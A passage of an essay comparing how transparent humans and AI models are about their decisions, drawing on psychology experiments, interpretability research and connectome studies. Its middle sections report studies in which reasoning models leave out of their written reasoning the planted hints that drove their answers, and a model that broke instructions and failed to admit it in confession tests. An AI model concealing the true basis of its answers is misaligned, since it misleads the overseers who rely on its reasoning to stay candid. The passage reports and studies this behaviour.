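Here each *x* is the option's score on one fact, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that fact. Suppose somebody gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to her. A home that scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.5, so she chooses the first. After 100 such choices, a computer can estimate the weights that best fit her choices. Many people simplify, for instance by considering only one fact, so the researchers also fitted models of several shortcuts. Only 40% of participants used the full method. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did,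 and Morris and colleagues think this probably distorted those studies' estimates of how well people know themselves.

The researchers compared reported and estimated weights by correlation, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of home choices, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single fact, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision researchers had predicted 0.44 for homes.

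If people explain their choices only as an outsider would, an outsider should explain them equally well. Morris and colleagues showed new participants all of another person's choices and paid them to work out that person's weights. Their correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their own choices that others can't work out from watching them, although the researchers acknowledge that this knowledge might be memories of past choices or a theory about their own tastes.

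The conditions favoured accurate self-reports, because participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the table contained everything they were supposed to consider. The questionnaire gave them no way to report other influences, such as a tendency to pick whichever home appeared on the right. Morris and colleagues also warn that in choices about other people, we may prefer not to know our biases or not to admit them. A loan officer who works from a form listing income and debts is in much the same position as their participants, but one who decides in the first few seconds because he likes or dislikes the applicant is closer to the students who blamed the teacher's accent.

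Individuals' accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of their own insight didn't predict it. A bank therefore couldn't use such ratings to identify the staff who explain their decisions most reliably.

### Macbeth buys an apartment

Adam Morris also worked on a similar test for language models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, further training on the choices of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between apartments, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character weighed five facts, using weights the researchers drew at random from −100 to +100. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

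So the researchers knew what the models were supposed to have learned. To confirm that the models had learned it, they had them make new choices. The weights estimated from those choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had drawn. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and report only how heavily each fact counted, so the models had no earlier choices from which to infer the answer. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense either, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

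| How closely reported weights matched the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, asked about the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same models, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

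For the new characters in the last two rows, the models relied on preferences they already had. Training on correct reports therefore improved their reports about weights the researchers hadn't given them.

Plunkett and colleagues say that the trained models are about as accurate as people. The comparison is loose because the models answered for imaginary characters, and the human study averaged a separate correlation for each person. But GPT-4o, which nobody designed to explain itself, clearly did better than guessing.

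The researchers don't claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose low ceilings might also have made it inclined to say that low ceilings matter, without any introspection. This matters less for getting accurate reports about apartment choices than for the hope that the skill will extend to influences nobody has measured. So far the evidence covers only choices between two options with five listed facts, and people also answer questions about such choices well.

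### Hints that models leave out

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. This working looks like an explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it accurately explains the model's choice. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably why. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

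This is a better test of cause than the stocking experiment because researchers can put the same question to the same model under both conditions, whereas they can't make a shopper forget the stockings and choose again with the order changed. They can therefore identify the probable cause of a particular answer as well as a tendency in a group, though they have to allow for a little chance variation in the model's answers.

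Ordinary language models may be worse at disclosing hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32b and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking disclosed hints much more often than ordinary models did, but the research tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people.

Anthropic's percentages come from questions with planted hints, so we can't infer from them how often models hide the basis of an ordinary answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and argue well for both answers. At least one of those arguments can't be a sound account of how the model reached its answer, though we can't tell from the contradiction what the real basis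 was. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less often than other models, but still did so sometimes.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that such studies test what a model volunteers, whereas they asked their models directly. People's answers also depend on whether they are asked directly. Hardly any of the students who said Tide mentioned the word pairs unprompted, but when the psychologists asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of students said they had probably had an effect. Those answers weren't reliable, since for some target words no students credited the pairs, and for others more than twice as many did as the pairs could have influenced. Still, comparing what a model mentions unprompted in its working with a person's answers to direct questions gives the person an easier test.

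### Planting a thought

Researchers can also plant a cause inside a language model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one.

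Lindsey also ran an experiment similar to the card trick. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when he also added the activation pattern for "bread" earlier in the conversation, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

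Claude was better at disowning "bread" than people were at disowning the wrong face, though a stray word is much easier to spot. Changing the earlier activations changed Claude's answer, which suggests that Claude drew on a record of its own previous activity as well as on how odd the word looked. A success rate of 20% is far too low to rely on, but it counts against the view that everything a model says about itself is imitation of human talk.

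### Reasons as promises

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people confabulate but thinks the double-standard argument ignores what happens after they give a reason. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with just as little, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency rather than conclude that experience matters to her only on some days. Giving the reason commits her to applying it, and she will probably try to do so. Even if the reason was false when she gave it, it becomes a better guide to what she will do next.

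He supports this with later choice-blindness experiments. When people who had defended the wrong face saw the same pair again, they tended to choose the face they had defended. In a study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a political statement, and the researchers then misled some of them into believing they had supported the opposite view. Many didn't notice and argued for it. A week later, their opinions still differed from their original ratings, especially if they had given reasons.

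These experiments show people sticking to a choice or an opinion, but Peters's argument requires them to stick to a reason. A man who says he picked a face for its earrings would have to start favouring earrings. Peters infers that people mostly live up to the reasons they give, mainly because we seldom accuse one another of acting against them. But accusations could also be rare because few of us can check. For example, a refused loan applicant doesn't see the loan officer's other files.

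The follow-up studies are also a little worrying, because people became loyal to opinions that an experimenter had planted. A loan officer might turn down an applicant because he dislikes her, but say it was because she hadn't been in her job long enough. If he then feels bound by that reason, he may start refusing other people who recently changed jobs, whose loans he would previously have approved. This would make his explanations more accurate but might make his decisions worse.

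Peters does not dispute that machines may be more accurate or more transparent overall. He argues only that people are sometimes more transparent, especially in professions such as medicine and law where colleagues check each other's reasoning. He compares people with an opaque program that is explained by a second program, which has no influence on the first. If a model that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explanation names age because the two are correlated in the records, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it.

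### Does a model keep to its reasons?

A language model differs from that pair of programs because one network produces both the decision and the reason. The model generates each new word from all the text so far in the conversation, including any reasons it has already given, so a stated reason can affect what the model does next.

*Lie to Me* describes experiments that tested how strong this effect is. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who published the experiments in 2023, cut Claude models' written reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If the models were bound by what they had written, an inserted mistake should often have changed the final answer. The researchers found that the answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. So a reason in the conversation has some influence on what a model says next, but people shouldn't rely on the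 model to follow it.

What a model says in one conversation normally has no influence on later ones, because its weights don't change and the earlier text is gone unless the product stores it and supplies it again. If a model tells one applicant that her short time in her job counted against her, this doesn't affect how it treats the next applicant.

However, fixed weights give a model much of the consistency that people need commitments to achieve. A bank can run the same application through the same model next month and get the same result, apart from any randomness in the model's output. It can also check the stated reason by increasing the applicant's listed time in her job and running the model again. A model's false reason won't become true, as a person's may when he starts acting on it, but it is easier to expose. The bank can also make the commitment itself. If it tells a woman that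 another €3,000 of income would have been enough, it can promise to lend to her when she earns that much, and keep that promise even after replacing the model.

Training could make a model's stated reasons match its choices by changing either one. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give reports that fit their choices. The first stage of their experiment suggests that training choices to fit the reports would also work, since 50 examples per character were enough to bring the models' choices close to randomly picked weights. A developer could ask a model for its reasons and then train it on decisions that follow them, though Plunkett and colleagues didn't try this. Such training would give the model something like the self-correction that Peters finds in people, although the developer would be doing the correcting. It might also make the model less accurate, if the stated reasons were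 simpler than whatever had made its decisions good.

A developer can also reward a model for honesty in a separate report. In December 2025, OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answers with a "confession" listing any instructions it had broken. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. A confession is easier to check than an explanation of a choice, because the tester knows what the instruction was. Rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks good is riskier. Plunkett and colleagues note that researchers widely consider it unsafe, since it could teach a model to deceive, and developers who monitor the reasoning need it to stay candid.

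All this training requires someone to know the right answer. Plunkett and colleagues could grade a report about the weight given to Macbeth's ceilings because they had chosen that weight. An honest report would be most useful when nobody has identified the motive, but then nobody can grade it. The researchers hope that training on cases they can check will carry over to cases they can't.

### What an accurate report leaves out

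People can report quite well how they weighed a short list of openly relevant facts, but much less well when something off the list affected them, such as the order of the options or a dislike of the person involved. Similarly, models can report how they weighed listed facts but leave out hints that affected their answers. Whether people or models are more transparent depends on the decision and on how hard anyone has tried to check their explanations, so the claim that people are as opaque as machines is too broad to be much use.

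Neither kind of report, however accurate, gives a mechanistic explanation. The weights in these studies describe how choices change when the facts change, and researchers estimated them from the choices, without examining a brain or a network. Morris and colleagues doubt that their participants could report the lower-level details of how the mind carries out a choice. Similarly, even if GPT-4o reported perfectly how strongly Macbeth prefers low ceilings, its report wouldn't identify the parts of the network that produce that preference. A refused applicant doesn't need that information, but an assessor might if she wants to know what else those parts do.

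A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one pathway estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

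## Experiments on why people demand more explanation from machines

If a person adds 36 and 59 in her head and says she carried the 1, hardly anyone would ask for a brain scan to check. Supporters of the double-standard argument suspect that we demand less explanation from people because we wrongly think we understand them. Psychologists have tested this idea.

### Rating a judge and an algorithm

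Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran the same experiment in three settings, with about 400 online participants in each. Each participant read about one decision-maker, either a human or an algorithm. In the first, a judge or COMPAS, the program from the Loomis case, assessed whether a prisoner would reoffend if released. The other two settings were screening job applicants from recorded interviews and diagnosing osteoarthritis from MRI scans.

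Participants rated how well they understood how the decision-maker worked, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave their rating straight away, while the other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they got stuck. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had used this method in 2002 to show that people feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and they measure it by how far ratings fall after people try to explain.

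| Decision-maker | Average rating before explaining | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Hiring algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Scan-reading algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Before explaining, participants rated their understanding of the human 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than their understanding of the machine, a gap of roughly one standard deviation. Having to explain narrowed the gap by 1.0 to 1.2 points. Bonezzi and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.02 to 0.03 for this narrowing, which means that it accounts for 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings once the experiment's other effects are set aside. That share is small because individuals' ratings varied so much, but a whole point on a seven-point scale is a substantial change.

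The second rating is still only an impression. Someone might be able to follow a radiologist's reasoning without being able to write it down, and so rate herself too low. But most people probably don't know how to read an MRI scan, so the lower ratings are likely closer to the truth.

### Why the judge seems easier to understand

Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume the judge does much the same. They call this projection, and expect people to do it less with algorithms because algorithms seem less like them.

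To test this, they told some of another 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess a prisoner's risk, and told the rest that ordinary people are very bad at it. Although neither statement was about judges, ratings of the judge fell by 1.38 points after the explanation task among those told it was easy, and by only 0.48 among the others. For the algorithm, the falls were 0.72 and 0.91, which didn't differ significantly. Participants' ratings of their own understanding also correlated more strongly with their ratings of the judge (0.76) than with those of the algorithm (0.48).

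In a third experiment, some participants first described what made them different from a radiologist. This reduced the later fall in their ratings of the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36. Describing how they differed from an algorithm made no significant difference to their ratings of it.

This is good evidence that projection contributes to the illusion, although Bonezzi and colleagues don't think it is the only cause. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, Young (2022) suggests another reason why people ask judges for less explanation. Becoming a judge takes years of competition, so people may treat a successful career as evidence that the judge's methods are sound. That would be a form of behavioural validation, and an algorithm with a good record could earn trust in the same way.

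### One extra line in an advertisement

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about doctors. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, people thought they understood a human provider's decisions better than an algorithm's, and this made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. Briefly explaining how the algorithm worked made them more willing to use it.

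The researchers then advertised a skin cancer app on Google. One advertisement said that the app's algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said that the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times, and people clicked on the second about twice as often as the first (6.4% against 3.3%).

The extra words reveal almost nothing about how the algorithm compares moles, and a company could use them just as truthfully to advertise an inaccurate app. At least some of the public demand for explanation therefore seems to be for the feeling of understanding, which is much easier to provide than a mechanistic explanation. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it, but were poor at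 predicting its decisions in new cases.

Explanations can make people less careful. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, researchers gave evaluators a language model's recommendations on real entries to a social impact competition. The recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding written explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the advice and less likely to challenge the model when it was wrong, but didn't improve their decisions further.

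### Accuracy against explanation

The public is also willing to give up explanation for accuracy. For *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants in representative American and British samples rated the importance of understanding an AI system at about 3.7 out of 5, on average across a wide range of uses. They cared more when the stakes were high or when the system allocated something scarce, such as vaccines. In a separate study, the importance participants gave to explanation hardly changed as the system's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%.

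The researchers then had participants move a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average, participants leaned towards accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They leaned slightly further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanation more. The researchers call this extra effect extremely small in the larger of these studies, which had 1,344 participants.

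*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* reports a similar result from citizens' juries, whose members gave explanation less weight in healthcare than elsewhere. Many members of the public therefore seem to agree with London about medicine, at least when somebody guarantees the system's accuracy.

In practice, nobody can guarantee that a system will be as accurate in new conditions as it was in tests. People who choose the accurate system on the slider aren't necessarily willing to use one without that guarantee. Nussberger and colleagues use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that we gain without understanding them. They give the example of an effective drug with an unknown mechanism, which may turn out to be dangerous in combination with other drugs. They expect similar trouble when several AI systems interact.

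A newer survey, reported in *Position* (2026), removed the trade-off by asking people to suppose that several AI systems were equally accurate. Of those asked, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer one that reasoned like a human. It's easy to say yes, since one imaginable situation is enough. Both this question and Nussberger's slider compare AI systems only with each other, so neither shows whether people hold humans to a lower standard.

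### Buckner's unflattering mirror

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that AI's expert critics also overrate human thought. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) considers four common complaints about deep networks: that they need too much data, that tiny changes to an image can fool them, that they are opaque, and that they find ways to collect rewards without learning the task. Buckner responds by examining humans just as critically.

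AlphaGo played more than 100 million games of Go against versions of itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that human learning involves many more examples than people commonly suppose. He also argues that people are notorious for chasing rewards in the wrong way and that their decisions are opaque too. The card trick with the photographs supports the last point.

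Buckner calls the critics' mistake anthropofabulation, which means judging a nonhuman's performance against an inflated picture of human ability. He takes the idea from the study of animal minds. Researchers in that field spent decades learning to avoid the mistake Hans's admirers made, which was to see human thoughts in animals. More recently, they began to worry about missing abilities that animals do have.

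Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf make a related charge about language models in *Anthropocentric bias* (2024). Linguists usually assume that a person who makes a grammatical slip knows the rule and that something interfered, but critics may conclude that a model making the same slip never learned the rule. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that competing circuits inside the network may also interfere with a model's use of a rule it has learned. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this unequal treatment comes from a reasonable wish not to credit models with human abilities too easily, but they warn against "fighting one bias by entrenching another".

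Judging machines by human standards can also make them look more capable than they are. Some researchers give language models medical licensing exams. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that such tests rest on assumptions about people that may not hold for AI. A model may have memorised far more than any student could, so passing is weaker evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar patient.

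Buckner mainly asks whether networks learn and think in ways fundamentally unlike ours. If he is right, opacity is no reason to deny that a network is intelligent. But we still have to decide whether to rely on it, just as we can accept that a chimpanzee is intelligent, despite its opaque brain, without relying on it to prescribe drugs.

### A biased demand can still be justified

Even if people demand more explanation from machines because they overrate their understanding of other people, that doesn't make the demand wrong. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. A man who refuses to board an aircraft because its number is unlucky has a bad reason, but the aircraft may still be unsafe.

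The origin of a belief does matter when nothing else supports it. If someone wants more explanation from COMPAS only because judges seem easier to understand, and that impression fades when she tries to explain how judges decide, she needs another reason. Amodei has another reason in the case of language models. He worries that they might deceive their testers, and that worry doesn't depend on finding judges transparent. Bonezzi and colleagues recruited members of the public online, so their results provide little evidence about why safety researchers want mechanistic explanations.

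Experts can have illusions of understanding too, but these may well make them too confident about AI. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people who have one explanation tend to stop looking for a better one. A researcher who knows gradient descent thoroughly could easily mistake that for knowing what the trained network does.

A demand for explanation can be worth meeting even if it is biased. Hatherley and colleagues expect harm when doctors ignore opaque software, and that harm would occur whether or not the doctors are being reasonable. Preventing it is a reason for a hospital to choose readable software, but an equally good reason to try to change the doctors' minds.

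Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that we may be holding algorithms to unreasonably high standards of transparency, particularly when the algorithms are more accurate than people. But in their first experiment, trying to explain the decision process lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the judge by more than two points, and of how well they understood the algorithm by less than one. This suggests that participants had mainly overestimated their understanding of the judge. One way to correct this would be to ask judges for more explanation.

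Comparing human and AI decision-makers can raise or lower people's concern. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in several European countries. People who thought about AI first became more worried about discrimination by human recruiters, while those who thought about human discrimination first became less worried about AI. In Bonezzi's experiments, each person rated only a human or only an algorithm, so no participant knowingly applied two standards. Some might have changed their ratings if they had seen both.

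People can also have suspect reasons for demanding little explanation. Alex Chan's loan experiment, described by Harvard, paid some participants in a way that gave them a lender's interests. When the fairness of the decisions was prominent, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the AI's explanations than those with neutral pay. The difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the applicants' demographic information, which suggests that these participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination.

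### Predicting people and predicting GPT-4o

Projection can be accurate because people resemble one another. A woman who dislikes losing money is usually right to guess that a stranger will too. She may be able to predict what he will do even if she can't explain how his mind works.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how well this works with a language model. Participants made economic choices involving risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy. They then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for coming close. The researchers describe the predictions with this formula:

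predicted choice = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × *b*

Here *b* is the difference between the model's real choice and the average person's. The number *ρ* measures how far someone projects her own tastes onto the model, and *r* measures how much of the real difference she expects. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect predictor has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1.

Suppose people invest $50 out of $100 on average and the model invests $80, so *b* is 30. A cautious woman who would invest $30 herself, with *ρ* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.2, predicts 12 + 30 + 6 = $48. Her prediction is $32 too low, mostly because she expects the model to behave like a typical person.

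The real participants made both mistakes. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals' predictions followed their own preferences. Participants with more experience of AI did no better. When the researchers repeated the experiment but asked for predictions about other people, participants projected their own preferences about as much as they had with GPT-4o, but their predictions were substantially more accurate.

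The feeling of understanding people better than machines, which Bonezzi found, may therefore be an illusion about mechanism and still reflect a real advantage in prediction. In a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, which He and colleagues also cite, participants saw how a person or a language model had done on one task and guessed how that person or model would do on another. They guessed well about people but poorly about language models. This means an examiner learns more from a few good answers by a person than from the same answers by a model, so it is sensible to ask for further evidence about the model.

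People may demand more explanation from machines partly because models work in unfamiliar ways. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) uses the word "alienness" for models that match human behaviour by nonhuman means. Its examples include a small network that learned a kind of addition using trigonometry, and models that rank 3.11 above 3.9. The latter error is now old, but few people would expect it from a system that could write a competent essay.

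With chatbots, projection seems to make people less cautious. Participants in a study by He and colleagues expected GPT-4o to be more like them than it was, which the researchers show could lead people to hand over too many decisions. Projection can even mean that improving a model leaves people worse off. Suppose a woman with average tastes would lose 2 points by deciding for herself, and the loss from using the model is the square of its error. The model's error is 3, so she would lose 9 points by using it. With *r* = 0.5, she expects an error of 1.5 and a loss of 2.25, so she decides for herself. If developers reduce the error to 2.5, she expects a loss of about 1.6 and hands the decision over. She then loses 6.25 points, about three times as much as when she decided for herself.

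### Telling bias from caution

To separate bias from caution, researchers could show each participant a human and a machine that had been equally accurate on the same cases and whose mistakes would have equal consequences. Participants would say how much explanation they wanted from each, then predict what each would do in new cases, including some unlike the earlier ones. Demanding more explanation from the machine even when they could predict it just as well would be evidence of bias, while demanding more from whichever they found harder to predict would suggest caution.

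The experiment should also include an empty explanation, like the extra words in the skin cancer advertisement. Someone who wants explanations to avoid harm shouldn't be satisfied by one that doesn't help her predict mistakes. He et al. provided part of the evidence by showing that people predict GPT-4o less well than they predict one another, but they didn't measure how much explanation people wanted.

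A safety team's demand to examine a model's internals needs a different test, because the team is worried about rare failures that ordinary predictions would miss. Researchers could give two teams the same test results for a model with a hidden fault and let only one team examine the model's internals. If that team was no better at finding the fault or predicting when it would appear, the demand would be hard to justify as caution, even if it didn't come from bias.

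## Complete wiring diagrams of a chip, a worm and a fly

Access to a model's internals helps a safety team only if the team can work out what the parts do. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains, and many hope more data will solve it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that hope on a system people already understand.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had stripped the casing off some of the chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, were connected. They then wrote a simulator that reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to run the opening seconds of Donkey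 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record everything the chip did and disable any part of it, which no biologist can do with an animal.

They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineering students learn one. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits it needs. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to a circuit called an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

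### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

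Damage to one part of a brain can stop one behaviour even if that part doesn't exist to produce it. Similarly, a transistor whose loss stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games belongs to something like an adder, which Donkey Kong happened to need before its first frame and the others didn't. A fourth game might need it too, so it would be a mistake to call the part a Donkey Kong transistor.

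Another reason the chip couldn't contain a Donkey Kong transistor is that the games differ because of the programs on their cartridges, and the chip is the same for all of them. Brains and trained networks store much of what they have learned in their own connections, so they could contain parts that specialise in one thing, like the car detector Amodei describes. The chip is therefore a rather harsh test of this method. Jonas and Kording think the results would have meant more if they had made the processor repeat a single operation, such as addition, while they disabled its parts.

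### What the other methods found

The other methods also produced results that resembled findings in neuroscience. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to light. Jonas and Kording knew that the five example transistors they presented had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

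Some findings were correct. One method, which groups transistors by their connections, identified those that store information and those that reverse a signal. Another tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. A third method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording recognised these matches because they already had a list of 25 important signals for comparison. None of the methods revealed the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

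Jonas and Kording accept the obvious objection that brains differ from processors, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The 6502 has only one physical type of transistor, does the same thing every time, and is tiny compared with a brain. Neurons come in hundreds of types, have far more inputs than transistors, behave somewhat randomly, and can sometimes take over the work of damaged neighbours. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 over a few years.

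This is a good answer on size and noise but a weaker one on organisation. Jonas and Kording concede that studying what individual neurons respond to may be more justified in brains than in chips, because brain areas seem more specialised, although they suspect that this specialisation is partly an illusion. Their test was also narrow, since the simulated games only started up and nobody played them. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a processor with better experiments and theories. For example, someone who suspected that it contained an adder could look for one.

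### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

Lack of data can't explain why the methods failed on the chip, but a great deal of data on animals is still missing. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues in Cambridge published its connectome, a map of the connections between them, in 1986. The work took more than ten years, according to Libertad Digital's *Recrean el mapa de las 166.000 neuronas de la mosca* (2026). Gerry Rubin, who arrived at the laboratory as a student in 1971, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team had hoped to automate the work. Their computer wasn't powerful enough, so they traced neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers.

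Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the worm's wiring diagram, together with experiments in which they killed particular neurons with a laser, to identify the circuit that makes the worm move away from a touch. But the diagram doesn't reliably show how signals spread. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect neurons they aren't directly connected to.

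Researchers published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. It covers about 140,000 neurons, and correcting the computers' tracing took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). Mineault describes a connectome as a table in which each entry gives the number of synapses, or connections, from one neuron to another. The table can also record whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. It doesn't give the exact strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of each neuron.

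A connectome is also a snapshot of one dead animal. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and hunger or fear can change how a circuit responds without rewiring it. The small group of neurons that drives a crab's stomach produces different rhythms with the same wiring, depending on which chemicals are present. Individuals may also differ, and The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that researchers will need many more maps to learn how much brains vary naturally from fly to fly.

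### Predicting what a fly will do

Even so, the wiring can predict a lot. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 of the fly's neurons using the number of synapses between each pair and the likely chemical messenger of each neuron. The simulation updates each neuron's voltage *v* using two equations:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*₀)) / 20

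d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5

Time *t* is in milliseconds, *v*₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When another neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, or falls by that amount if the other neuron is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. With these values, a single incoming signal must arrive through at least about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so a neuron usually needs several inputs close together in time.

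The 0.275 was the only number Shiu and colleagues adjusted. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the signal reached a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths.

They then tested the model on living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron and checking whether the proboscis extended. It did for ten of the 11 types that the model had predicted would cause extension, and for four of the 95 that it had predicted wouldn't. The model was right about 95% of the time, though predicting "no" every time would have been right about 87% of the time. It's more impressive that the model found ten of the 14 types that caused extension. Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test overall, 91% were consistent with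 the experiments, or 84% if this screen is excluded.

One successful prediction was surprising, because earlier work had suggested that the taste neurons involved attract flies to salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both effects. However, every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so the model can't show what happens when an inhibitory neuron quiets another that is normally active. It also failed on a neuron that seems to rely on the kind of chemical signalling that spoiled predictions in the worm.

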